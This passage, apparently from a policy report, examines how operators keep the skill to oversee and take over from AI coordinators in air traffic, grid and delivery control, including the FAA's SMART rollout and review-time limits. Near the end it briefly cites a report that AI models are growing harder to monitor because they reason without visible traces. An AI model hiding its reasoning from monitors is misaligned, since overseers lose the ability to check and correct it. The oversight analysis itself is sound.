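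The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing systems that only gather and analyze information with systems that also recommend or choose an action. The correlation rose to +0.68 in routine operation and fell to −0.90 after failures. People who no longer work out what to do seem less ready to take over.

By this measure, an advisory system is on the riskier side of the boundary because it selects the action, such as a reroute, even though a person must approve it. If a tool only predicts which sectors will be overloaded, the flow manager still decides what to do.

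However, the figure of −0.90 should be read cautiously because it seems to rest on only two experiments. Just nine of the 18 measured performance after a breakdown, and only three used experts. The Australian highlighting experiment also shows that a system on the supposedly safer side can badly mislead people.

A test with professionals gave a different result. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator, with computerized procedures that automated different amounts of the work. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. They concluded that designers should be careful about applying findings from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

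Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a fair test. They are defending their own theory, but their main objection is strong. The failure in the simulator was a valve that didn't close, while the computerized procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself fails. They also object that:

- the awareness test asked which measurements were important, and not what their current values were
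- eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference
- the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more cut off from the process as automation increased.

The nuclear result is still useful for control rooms. In many emergencies, a runway closes or a power line fails while the software keeps working. An AI coordinator might help in those cases but leave people less prepared for when it fails. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect is still an open question in complex workplaces.

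### How close the experiments come to a control room

Participants in these studies usually know they are in an experiment, and many expect something to go wrong. In the 2025 experiment with 204 students, the software failed once every 15 minutes on average. The UK flight-planning program failed in a comparable way once in about 1,800 days. A controller who has never seen a system fail has much less reason to look for a failure, so the measured delays could be shorter than those in real operations.

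On the other hand, students had only hours of training, and a professional might recover much faster. It isn't clear which error is larger. The experiment with experienced controllers suggests that expertise doesn't remove the problem, but it can't show how much expertise reduces it.

These experiments also expose operators to automation only briefly. In the air traffic simulation in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026), each phase lasted eight minutes, including the one in which the automation malfunctioned. Such a test can reveal misplaced trust or lost awareness, but it is too short to show skill decay. Researchers have therefore mostly studied skill decay and takeover separately. A controller who has supervised an AI coordinator for five years could have misplaced trust, lost awareness and decayed skills at once, and none of these experiments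 tests that combination.

There is even less evidence on grid operators. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a neural network that recommends how to keep a grid within its limits if a piece of equipment fails. Their method is sensible, but they tried it on only one person. They recorded how long the operator took, how many changes the operator made and how far the grid exceeded its limits, and they also used a trust questionnaire and a heart monitor.

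Grid control also differs from the air traffic tasks in these experiments. A student who spots two converging aircraft can send one higher, but a grid engineer may have to find a combination of switches and power plants that relieves one line without overloading another. This work resembles the navigation and diagnosis tasks that gave airline pilots trouble more than it resembles hand flying, so grid skills may suffer more from lack of practice. No experiment described here has tested this directly.

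The air traffic experiments also do not show how people supervise current AI. The software in the two Australian experiments from 2025 followed a script, made mistakes that the researchers had chosen, and offered no explanations. A modern AI system could explain a bad plan persuasively, which might make misplaced trust worse, or it could flag its own uncertainty and help people decide what to check.

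### Doctors who had worked with AI

The most relevant field evidence on AI and skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps (bowel growths that can become cancerous) on the live video. Once the clinics had the system, their doctors used it in some examinations but not in others.

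The researchers looked only at examinations without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common kind of precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

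This study avoids several weaknesses of the laboratory work. The doctors were experts treating real patients, they used AI for months, and the researchers compared results from before and after the clinics introduced it. But the study can't prove that AI caused the drop. The clinics did not randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI, and the patients in the two periods were different people. The clinics were also busier in the second period, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

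If AI was the cause, it is still unclear what the doctors lost. They knew when the system was off, so they had no reason to wait for its markers, and they had not been following someone else's examination, which suggests that they lost skill. But three months is a short time to forget something practiced thousands of times. The doctors may instead have got used to searching less carefully and kept doing so without AI. That habit might be quicker to correct than a lost ability, but the study didn't test whether detection recovered.

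The doctors' task resembles an air traffic controller's in one respect, since both involve searching a screen for something that software usually points out. The result therefore gives reason to doubt that visual scanning always holds up as well as it did in Casner's pilots. The task is much less like running a power grid, because a doctor examines one patient at a time and doesn't have to work out how a decision will affect neighboring regions.

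The doctors in the colonoscopy study also never had to take over from a failing system. Each examination without AI was done without it from the start, with a new patient and no backlog. A controller who takes over in the middle of a busy afternoon inherits traffic that the software has arranged, perhaps more densely than people would have. Even a controller with undiminished skill would need time to understand that traffic, and the study did not measure that delay.

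*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) recommends that surgeons maintain and regularly test their ability to work without AI, as pilots practice manual flying. But the pilots in Casner's study had mostly kept their ability to fly by hand and had more trouble tracking the flight and diagnosing faults. A surgeon who practiced only the hand movements could therefore neglect the skills most at risk.

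A control room could repeat the Polish comparison by recording how well staff work before an AI tool arrives and then during planned shutdowns of the tool. Because staff would know about the shutdowns in advance, the results would mainly reflect their skill and working habits. To measure awareness and trust as well, the control room would need unexpected failures, which it could create safely only in a simulator.

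## Training and job design that keep operators skilled

When software takes over a task, operators can keep the skill by practicing it in training or by still doing the task as part of their daily work. Regulators already require some practice, mainly for blackouts, equipment failures and other emergencies. Most of these rules predate AI coordinators, but they show how regulators try to preserve skills that operators rarely use.

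### Rules for grid operators

North American companies must staff their grid control desks with operators who hold a NERC certificate, which requires passing an exam. Certificates have traditionally lasted three years. To renew them, operators have needed 140 to 200 hours of continuing education, depending on their role, including at least 30 hours of simulation.

Companies must also train their own operators. NERC used to require at least 32 hours of emergency training per operator each year but left this minimum out of a newer standard. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the change in *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014). NERC had argued that a fixed number of hours made no sense because companies differ so much in the risk they pose to the grid.

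Under the newer standard, NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, a company must:

1. list the real-time tasks that affect the grid's reliability, and review the list every year
2. train its operators for those tasks
3. verify at least once that each operator can do each assigned task, and check again within six months if a task is new or has changed
4. provide emergency training with a simulator or similar technology, if the company is responsible for certain limits that protect the wider grid.

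The fourth requirement sets no hours or interval. The third does little to prevent skill decay, because an operator who once proved able to redispatch power plants by hand may never have to prove it again. If an AI system took over that task, a company might drop it from the list, which would end the training for it. A company that counts on its operators as a fallback should therefore make sure the list includes tasks they perform only when the AI system is off.

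FERC had earlier told NERC to find out whether it could measure how well training worked. The newer standard requires companies to evaluate their programs every year, but they can use trainee feedback or course evaluations as evidence, and neither shows how an operator would perform in an emergency.

The rules for restarting a grid after a blackout are stricter. Under NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, in the version that applies in British Columbia, control-room operators must have restoration training every year. Field staff with special switching tasks and staff who start "blackstart" generators, which can start without power from the grid, need at least two hours of training every two years. Companies must also test each of these generators at least once every three years. An AI coordinator's fallback also needs both trained staff and tested equipment, because staff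 can do little if the backup equipment doesn't start.

### Rules for controllers and pilots

The FAA's *Air Traffic Technical Training* (2024) requires air traffic controllers to complete 16 hours of national safety training a year, at least half of it led by an instructor. Controllers also need refresher training, including at least two hours in a simulator if their facility has access to one. Centers that handle high-altitude traffic must add at least one simulator hour on contingency plans for when a facility has to limit or stop its service.

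| Who | Type of training or practice | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operators | Simulated emergencies, at some companies | No set hours or interval |
| Grid operators | Restoring power after a blackout | Every year, no set hours |
| Field and generator staff with restoration tasks | Restoring power after a blackout | 2 hours every two years |
| US controllers | National safety training | 16 hours a year |
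| US controllers | Refresher training in a simulator | 2 hours a year |
| US controllers at high-altitude centers | Simulated contingency plans | 1 more hour a year |
| US airline pilots | Takeoffs and landings | 3 of each every 90 days |

Each facility chooses some of its own refresher topics. It must cover at least two of five equipment topics, which include working without radar and using backup equipment. A facility could therefore comply without covering either of these.

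The FAA also has rules for controllers who lose their "currency" because they haven't worked a position recently enough. During the first 30 days, a supervisor can recertify them without training. After that, they need on-the-job training for up to half the hours set for a new trainee. From 120 days, they may need as many hours as a new trainee, along with classroom and simulator training.

These rules account for how a few months away can weaken a controller's skills. But a controller who spent those months approving an AI system's instructions could lose the same skills yet stay current, because they would still be working the position.

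European rules tie training more closely to the fallback plan. According to *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), refresher training should prepare radar controllers for a loss of surveillance. They don't need a separate qualification to use emergency procedures, but if the plan is to keep providing service without radar, they should hold and maintain the qualification for that work. By the same logic, a center that plans to keep traffic moving without its AI coordinator needs more highly trained controllers than one that plans to clear the airspace and stop.

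In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload is low, but it set no minimum hours. Pilots can't easily practice at cruising altitude, because the reduced vertical spacing between aircraft there generally requires an autopilot to hold altitude. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to know how often pilots flew by hand.

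The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows why the type of practice matters. At high altitude, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the two copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to fly by hand after losing reliable airspeed, among other emergencies.

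### Evidence that practice helps

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots with less recent practice, particularly long-haul captains, flew less precisely. The study compared different groups of pilots, so other differences between the groups could explain part of this result. But the result fits the earlier experiment with beginners, in which a few refresher runs restored one group's skill.

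Neither study shows regulators how many hours of practice are enough. US controllers may need only two or three simulator hours a year, but they currently practice most of their skills every day at work. An AI coordinator would remove much of that practice, so the current minimum simulator hours would have to maintain many of the skills that controllers now maintain on the job.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

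Job design can replace some of the lost practice. For example, a flow manager could choose a reroute before seeing the software's. If the two differ, the manager compares them and makes the final choice. This makes the manager work through the problem first while still allowing the software to improve the decision.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design and two similar ones in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. People accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions with these designs than when they immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation. But they liked the most effective designs least, so busy operators may look for ways around them.

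Answering first may not teach people anything. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Lena Mamykina ran three experiments, also on food choices. Answering first and then seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation improved people's decisions, but they didn't learn from it. They did learn, and also made better decisions, when they saw only an explanation and had to reach their own conclusion. An experienced controller needs to retain a skill rather than learn a new one. Making the first decision might be enough for that, but these experiments didn't test it.

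GridOptions, a power-grid tool, is closer to the approach that produced learning. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, it gives engineers evidence for and against several possible actions instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Engineers still have to weigh the actions, but the tool chooses which ones to show, so engineers may get less practice at thinking of their own.

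Answering first also helps oversight because it leaves a record of what each operator would have done without help. Managers can use that record to see whether skills are fading and how often people and software make the same mistake. The drawback is that answering first takes time. Five minutes is manageable for a flow manager planning this afternoon's traffic, but not for a grid engineer who has four minutes to decide.

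### Handing selected cases to people

Software can also leave some cases entirely to people. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, people supervised an automated monitoring task. Those who did the task manually for ten minutes partway through later noticed more of the automation's failures than those who only supervised. This is good evidence that a short period of manual work restores attention, but the experiment was too short to test whether it preserves skill over years.

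It matters which cases operators handle. *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control* (Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues) describes CODA, an experimental system that measures controllers' brain and body signals and predicts their workload. When it predicts that a controller will be overloaded, it takes over some tasks. In early tests, controllers felt less burdened in heavy traffic and detected conflicts faster.

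CODA may help controllers when traffic is heavy but leave them with less practice at handling it themselves. If it always takes over at those times, they will work alone mainly in light traffic, and a failure at the busiest time would require the skill they had used least. Their simulator sessions should therefore concentrate on heavy traffic.

The problem with an assistant that warns when it is unsure is that it leaves people with the hardest cases. Antoine Marot and colleagues developed such an assistant for power grids, which alerts the operator in advance when it has low confidence in the actions it proposes. They built a competition around the idea, *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust*, in which each alarm used up part of a limited budget of operator attention, so an assistant could not raise an alarm about everything.

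The warning must come early enough for the engineer and the equipment to respond. If the engineer needs ten minutes to understand the problem and a power plant needs eight minutes to change its output, the alarm must come at least 18 minutes before the line overheats. The assistant must also detect when its output is uncertain. If it is wrong but its estimated confidence is high, it gives no warning, and operators who have learned to wait for warnings may not look for the error.

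Suppose a grid control desk makes 40 decisions in a shift and the AI assistant has low confidence in its answers to two. An engineer who gets only those two faces difficult cases without the routine practice needed to prepare for them. The assistant could also hand over four ordinary cases, chosen at random, and check the engineer's answers before they take effect. The engineer would then make six decisions per shift, and managers could compare their performance on easy and hard cases.

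Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags, to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. A control room could similarly measure how many errors operators catch by occasionally showing them a flawed plan that the software would block if they approved it. Too many flawed plans would waste operators' attention and could make them distrust good ones. Control rooms also shouldn't put imaginary aircraft on a live screen.

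### Learning from each other

Mussi and colleagues propose "co-learning", in which people and AI both improve by working together. A grid engineer would learn where the AI system is weak, and the system would learn from the engineer's corrections. The system could also show engineers patterns in their own decisions, such as a habit of always turning to the same power plant first.

Mussi and colleagues also suggest making the operator a "director" who sets goals for several AI agents, which would divide up the detailed work. They expect this to keep people more engaged than passively watching an AI system and approving its actions.

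This is a proposal, not an experimental result, and the researchers acknowledge that real examples of co-learning are still limited. A director would keep practicing how to set priorities, but might forget how to find the right combination of switches when the agents stop working. Co-learning could also make errors more correlated. If the engineer and the system pick up each other's habits, each becomes a less independent check on the other. Having operators answer before the system does in some cases would show whether this was happening.

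### What four hours a month would cost

Suppose a network has 200 operators who each spend four hours a month in a simulator, and a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year (these figures are invented). The training takes 200 × 4 × 12, or 9,600 hours a year, so the network needs six extra posts to cover it. At three hours a year per operator, the minimum for a US controller at a high-altitude center, the training would take only 600 hours, or less than half a post.

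At $100 an hour, the operators' time costs $960,000 a year. One instructor for every four operators adds $240,000, and running the simulator adds $300,000, for a total of $1.5 million. Virtual training could save some travel because it doesn't require students and instructors to be in the same place, as the European Union noted in a 2025 regulation on controller training.

If the central system has one serious failure every five years and each costs $100 million, the average loss is $20 million a year. The training then pays for itself if it prevents 7.5% of that loss. If each failure costs only $20 million, the training has to prevent 37.5% of the loss.

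Staffing the six posts may be harder than paying for them. If a control center is already short of staff, simulator training takes operators away from traffic, so the center has to hire more people or accept more delays on ordinary days.

### Can people take over at all?

A fallback plan works only if operators still have the skills it requires. If a plan assumes that controllers can handle 40 aircraft an hour without the AI system, but they have lost skill and can handle only 25, the plan will fail when it is needed.

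The main objection to training is that practice can't make people as fast as a computer. In the 2023 UK air traffic control failure, better typing would hardly have raised the small share of flight plans that staff could enter by hand.

When operators take over from the computer, they need to bring the traffic already in the system to a safe state, choose what goes first and hold back the rest. They don't need to match the computer's performance. This is still skilled work, because aircraft keep moving while controllers reduce the traffic, but it requires different training. Operators should practice slowing down a busy network as well as running a quiet one by hand.

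### Can people judge work they no longer do?

Another argument for training, that overseers who can't do a task can't judge it, is only partly true. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and automatic checks can cover much of a dispatch plan.

But people are most useful for catching errors that such checks miss, such as a plan that breaks no rule but relies on a power plant that often starts late. To spot that, an engineer needs to have made similar plans and seen them fail. The takeover experiments also linked skill at the manual task to better interventions. So the argument is sound for judgments that software can't check, and operators should keep practicing those.

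### Is practice itself dangerous?

Practicing for failures on real equipment can cause accidents. In 1967, a Delta Air Lines crew crashed near New Orleans while practicing a landing with two of four engines at low power, killing all six people on board and 13 on the ground. Airlines now practice such failures in simulators.

Simulators remove that danger, but they only include failures that someone has thought of. Practice on live traffic is more realistic, but operators would have to do it at quiet times, when conditions are least like an emergency. Railways are an exception because, as Mussi and colleagues point out, their signals work independently of the system that reschedules trains, so a poor rescheduling decision can't create a dangerous situation. Staff could practice on live traffic, though this would cause some delays. Controllers who separate aircraft have no equivalent protection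 while practicing, since the collision-avoidance unit is meant only as a last resort.

### Would the money be better spent elsewhere?

In the cost example, suppose a different automatic backup costs $3 million a year and prevents 60% of the loss, while training prevents 15%. The backup would be the better first purchase because it saves $12 million a year, for a net gain of $9 million, while training saves $3 million, for a net gain of $1.5 million.

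Once the network has that backup, the remaining loss is $8 million a year. If training still prevents 15% of that loss, it saves $1.2 million, which is less than it costs. But the remaining failures are those that neither automatic system could handle. If people are especially useful in those cases and prevent 30% of the loss, training saves $2.4 million and is worth buying in addition to the backup.

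The choice depends on whether skilled operators fail in the same situations as the backup. If both rely on the same wrong data, training adds little. If operators can phone a power plant or ask a pilot what is happening, they have information that the backup lacks. These figures cover only financial costs, and it might be reasonable to pay more for training that protects lives.

Where work can wait, as in most of logistics, an orderly automatic slowdown may be cheaper than either option. Flow managers can also hold aircraft on the ground, but someone still has to keep those already in the air apart.

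### Where skilled operators are worth the cost

Supporters of central AI coordination and supporters of distributed human judgment are right about different layers of control, mostly because the layers differ in how much time people have to act and whether the network can safely stop.

| Layer | Better investment | What people should practice |
|---|---|---|
| Flow management | Skilled people and an orderly slowdown | Cutting traffic quickly and choosing which flights go first |
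| Sector control | Skilled people, with limits on traffic | Separating aircraft without the AI system, in heavy traffic |
| Collision avoidance | Automatic equipment | Following its advice promptly and correctly |
| Dispatch and restoration | Skilled people and a different automatic backup | Redispatching by hand and restarting a dead grid |
| Automatic correction of output | A different automatic backup | Phoning instructions to power plants |
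| Governors and relays | Automatic equipment | Choosing and testing settings in advance |
| Logistics | An orderly slowdown for most goods | Finding urgent medical supplies, fuel and food, and moving them first |

Sector control is the hardest case, because controllers have only minutes to take over and the aircraft can't stop. Suppose a controller working alone can safely manage 15 aircraft, and an AI coordinator allows 25 into the sector. Even a highly skilled controller may be unable to take over that many. If the center limits the sector to 18 and practices moving three aircraft out quickly, the controller has a realistic chance, but the center gives up much of the extra capacity it bought the AI system for.

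## AI coordination tools in use and how they are overseen

The FAA's SMART tool provides advice on air traffic nationwide. In June 2026, the agency awarded a 12-year, $875 million contract to Air Space Intelligence, a software company that already worked with several airlines. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the contract covers a new main data system for the Command Center, as well as SMART, which uses that data to suggest changes to schedules and routes before aircraft take off.

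### How SMART works

SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington study its output and send recommendations to the Command Center, which forwards them to the facilities concerned. Managers there decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

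The FAA began limited use around Washington's three main airports on September 21, 2026. On November 10, it announced the expansion to all 22 centers that handle high-altitude traffic.

Officials have described the tool's purpose in different ways. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI" in October. The plan was to start with rescheduling flights that airlines had canceled because of bad weather. But AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* quotes Duffy as saying that a controller would get a notice to adjust one aircraft's path up to two hours before a conflict. Rescheduling canceled flights is ordinary flow management, but telling a controller which aircraft to move is much closer to separating traffic, and the FAA would need far stronger evidence that the tool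 is safe for that.

### What it has saved so far

According to the FAA, staff used SMART to reroute 180 flights in the 50 days to November 10. On average, each flight was 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel, for a total saving of 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons. Staff rerouted fewer than four flights a day this way, out of more than 45,000 nationwide.

These are the agency's own figures, and each saving compares a rerouted flight with an estimate of how it would have gone on its original route. Staff also chose which flights to reroute, presumably those with the most to gain. A reroute can delay other flights by filling another sector, and an average over the rerouted flights leaves out those delays. The FAA could get better evidence by preparing reroutes for several hundred flights, carrying out a random half of them, and comparing delays across the whole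 region.

The contract costs about $73 million a year. If a saved minute is worth $100, roughly what U.S. airlines say a minute of flying costs them, each reroute saves $1,000. The contract would pay for itself at 73,000 reroutes a year, or 200 a day. That is under 0.5% of flights but more than 50 times the rate so far. The comparison is biased against SMART because the contract also pays for the new data system and the first 50 days covered only one region. Still, the FAA has a strong reason to want many more recommendations, and people have to review all of them.

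Air Space Intelligence has a longer record with Flyways, a similar tool that Alaska Airlines has used since 2021. Flyways suggests routes to the dispatchers who plan the airline's roughly 1,500 daily flights. In Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), the airline credits the tool with cutting its fuel use by about a million gallons a year and its flying time by tens of thousands of hours.

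Those two numbers are hard to reconcile. Even 10,000 hours would mean only 100 gallons saved per hour, while the FAA's figures for SMART imply nearly 480. Perhaps the airline's figures cover different periods. A million gallons is also less than two gallons per flight, a small but useful saving. The FAA has to decide whose flights should wait, while an airline that shortens its own routes does not.

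### The objections to SMART

In an October letter, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause the tool (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation and knew of no effort to train staff. They had heard that some frontline workers learned of the launch only days ahead, or not at all. They understood that the FAA would evaluate the tool for 90 days before using it nationwide.

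The FAA's 90-day evaluation began on September 21 and runs until December 20, but the agency announced the expansion on day 50. It can still finish the evaluation, but it can no longer use the result to decide whether to expand. The first 50 days also missed the summer thunderstorm season and the Thanksgiving rush, and included hardly any winter weather. This is the most serious objection, because a planning tool is most likely to go wrong in unusual conditions, and the FAA most needs evidence about how it performs in them. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) notes that the agency's announcement did not answer the questions about testing and training.

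The controllers' union says it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART (Daleo, 2026, *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). Major airlines were involved and largely support it. But days before the launch, airlines still couldn't find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico.

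Twenty-four House Democrats asked on November 24 what data the FAA had used to validate the tool and how air traffic control would keep running if it failed. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, adds that they raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. These are only allegations, but if true, they matter a great deal for oversight because the people most likely to notice a bad recommendation would have learned to keep quiet.

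The lawmakers' fear of AI making life-or-death decisions is less convincing for SMART as it works now, because the tool doesn't separate aircraft. The FAA also ruled it out as a cause of the nationwide halt on November 13 because it doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The danger is indirect, since the FAA expects SMART to increase airspace capacity, among other benefits, and fuller sectors would use up the slack that controllers rely on.

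### AI in grid control rooms

Grid operators were calculating power plant output centrally long before modern AI. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, uses a program to find the cheapest combination of plant outputs that keeps power lines within their limits. The program runs at least every five minutes and sends each plant its target electronically. Nobody approves each target, but engineers check the program's inputs and limits, and operators can step in if the results look wrong. Because people wrote the program's rules, they can usually trace an odd target to the line or plant that caused it.

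Grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. ERCOT runs several demand forecasts side by side and publishes which one it is using. An error in a machine-learning forecast can affect every power plant in Texas without any AI system giving an order. If a wind power forecast is 2,000 MW too high, the dispatch program can work correctly and still leave the grid 2,000 MW short, unless operators have kept enough plants in reserve.

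In a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC said AI should help system operators, who remain responsible for the grid. NERC's rules are still consistent with that early position. Its glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so software could draft an order to disconnect a line, but a person would have to give it.

Newer tools have started with tasks that leave time for checking. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator planned to test Genie, a generative AI program, to read outage reports that engineers had been searching by hand. GridOptions, described in the previous section, comes from the Dutch grid operator TenneT. Its developers explained in a 2024 paper for CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, that it looks for ways to relieve lines expected to be overloaded the next day by changing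 how lines are connected. Neither tool switches a line or cuts off a customer by itself.

Learned systems are harder to investigate afterwards than a dispatch program. To find out why an operator relied on a bad forecast, an investigator needs the forecast, the data behind it and the exact version of the model. A utility that retrains its model every week and keeps only the latest version can't rerun last month's forecast. The investigator also needs a record of what the operator saw, since a forecast on the third screen may not have affected the decision.

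### Delivery routes at UPS

ORION, the routing program of the delivery company UPS, is a much larger deployment than SMART. Chuck Holland, Jack Levis and colleagues described it in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017). Each day, it orders the stops for the packages assigned to each of about 55,000 American drivers. It looks for short routes while keeping them fairly consistent from one day to the next.

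UPS spent more than $295 million on building and introducing ORION and expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year. That is about $5,500 to $7,300 per driver, or $22 to $29 per working day. UPS also expected to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 100,000 tons a year. These are the company's own estimates, but the savings per driver are modest enough to be believable.

ORION is central only in that a single program plans all the routes. Each route is nearly a separate problem, so a bad plan for one driver in Ohio doesn't overload another driver in Texas. A faulty update could still spoil thousands of routes on the same morning, but even then drivers could deliver most packages in an order they chose themselves.

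Oversight is also easier at UPS because each route is reviewed by the driver who follows it. The driver knows the streets, works from one plan all day, and soon finds out if it sends the truck to a closed road.

People close to the work can still misjudge a plan. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that some drivers couldn't see why ORION had them deliver in a neighborhood in the morning and come back later the same day. Sometimes the detour saved time elsewhere on the route. A driver who overrules every plan that looks odd will reject some of ORION's best plans along with its mistakes. Telling them apart requires a record of both the plan and the outcome.

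### One system to check, or many people checking

A central coordinator makes patterns of error easier to find. Suppose each of the FAA's 22 centers receives 20 recommendations a day, and a flaw spoils one in 1,000. Staff who look only at their own center's records will see a bad recommendation about every 50 days, while reviewers of the combined records will see one every two to three days. If it takes ten cases to recognize the flaw, those reviewers will find it in about three weeks, while a single center would need well over a year. Engineers can then correct the flaw everywhere at once, instead of persuading 22 groups of people to change a habit.

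A single program is also easier to test. Engineers can run it on ten years of past storms before anyone uses it, which they can't do with several thousand controllers.

Having many people review a plan gives more chances to catch an error. Suppose a national plan contains an error and each of the 22 local managers has a 20% chance of spotting it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If they all look at the same SMART display and assume that someone in Washington has already checked it, the chance could be close to 20%. A manager who spots the error can refuse the plan for one facility, but the other 21 will go ahead unless the warning reaches them in time.

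A network can have both advantages if it logs everything centrally and lets local people judge from their own information. For each recommendation, the log should include the data and software version behind it, who reviewed it, how long the review took, what they decided and why, and the outcome. In their October letter, the lawmakers asked whether the FAA records accepted and overridden recommendations.

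Logs of this kind may be less useful for explaining a coordinator's decisions if the coordinator is built on a general-purpose AI model. Such models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

### How long a reviewer has

The time available for checking a recommendation is easy to calculate:

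minutes per recommendation = reviewers × minutes each can spend on reviews ÷ number of recommendations

Suppose five specialists are on duty around the clock and spend half their time on reviews (the FAA's real staffing may be different). That gives them 3,600 minutes a day for reviews. Suppose also that a proper review takes ten minutes, since the specialist has to check the weather and the sectors along the new route, and perhaps call a facility. The table shows what happens as the software suggests changes to more of the country's 45,000 daily flights.

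| Share of flights | Recommendations a day | Time for each | Share that can get a proper check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45 | 80 minutes | All |
| 1% | 450 | 8 minutes | 80% |
| 5% | 2,250 | 96 seconds | 16% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 48 seconds | 8% |

In the last row, the FAA would need about 63 specialists on duty instead of five to check every recommendation properly. If a proper check catches 80% of bad recommendations and a glance catches 10%, five specialists would catch about 16% overall. In the 20-region example, the required catch rate was between 75% and 94%.

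At 200 recommendations a day, the break-even rate for the contract, specialists could spend an average of 18 minutes on each. But congestion comes in bursts. If a line of thunderstorms brings half of the day's recommendations within two hours, the specialists have three minutes for each, or six if they drop all their other work.

Three groups of people review SMART's recommendations, which should help catch errors. If each group independently catches 60% of the errors that reach it, together they catch about 94%. But if 30% of errors come from wrong data that all three groups see on the same platform, none of them can catch those errors, and the total drops to about 66%. A fourth reviewer using the same platform would add only about 3 percentage points. A phone call to the airport might reveal an error the reviewers can't see, such as a closed runway that the platform still shows as open.

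The FAA can save reviewers' time in better ways than asking them to hurry. A separate program can reject any plan that breaks a fixed limit before people review it, and sort the rest by how much harm a mistake could do. A reroute that adds one aircraft to a quiet sector hardly needs ten minutes of review, while one that moves 30 flights into a sector near its limit may need more. A second AI model could check the remaining plans, though it may make some of the same mistakes as the first. Or the FAA could cap the number of recommendations at what its staff can review, and accept a smaller benefit.

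### How advice becomes the decision

An advisory system makes the decisions in practice if removing the approval step would change almost nothing. The number of refusals isn't enough to establish this, because a manager who accepts 98% of recommendations may be carefully checking a very good tool or barely checking a mediocre one. To find out, managers at the FAA would have to compare the accepted recommendations with what staff would have done without the tool, and see whether the refusals improved the results.

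Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines were skeptical of Flyways until they saw its results, which convinced them fairly quickly. Good results are a sensible reason to trust a tool, but they also make checking it seem like wasted effort, so checking can decline without anyone deciding that it should. Earlier experiments showed that misplaced trust can let errors through.

The risk of blame also encourages managers to accept recommendations. A local manager who refuses a reroute will have to explain that decision if the afternoon ends in long delays, while one who accepts a reroute that causes the same delays can point to the forecast. Over a few years, even managers who are never told to accept the recommendations will learn that accepting them is safer for themselves.

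A manager's ability to check SMART also depends on what other data the manager can see. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford complains that none of the agency's facilities can see the whole national airspace in one picture. SMART is meant to provide that picture, which is a real benefit. But if SMART recommends a reroute because of congestion three sectors away, and only SMART can show that congestion, the local manager cannot prove it wrong. Keeping an independent source of traffic data at each facility would allow such checks, but it would cost money and look redundant on most days.

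Refusing also gets harder as other people act on the plan. Once one center has accepted a reroute, airlines load fuel for it and neighboring centers prepare for the traffic. A controller who then sees a problem can still turn the aircraft away, but doing so disrupts everyone who has prepared for the reroute. The lawmakers asked whether staff can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it.

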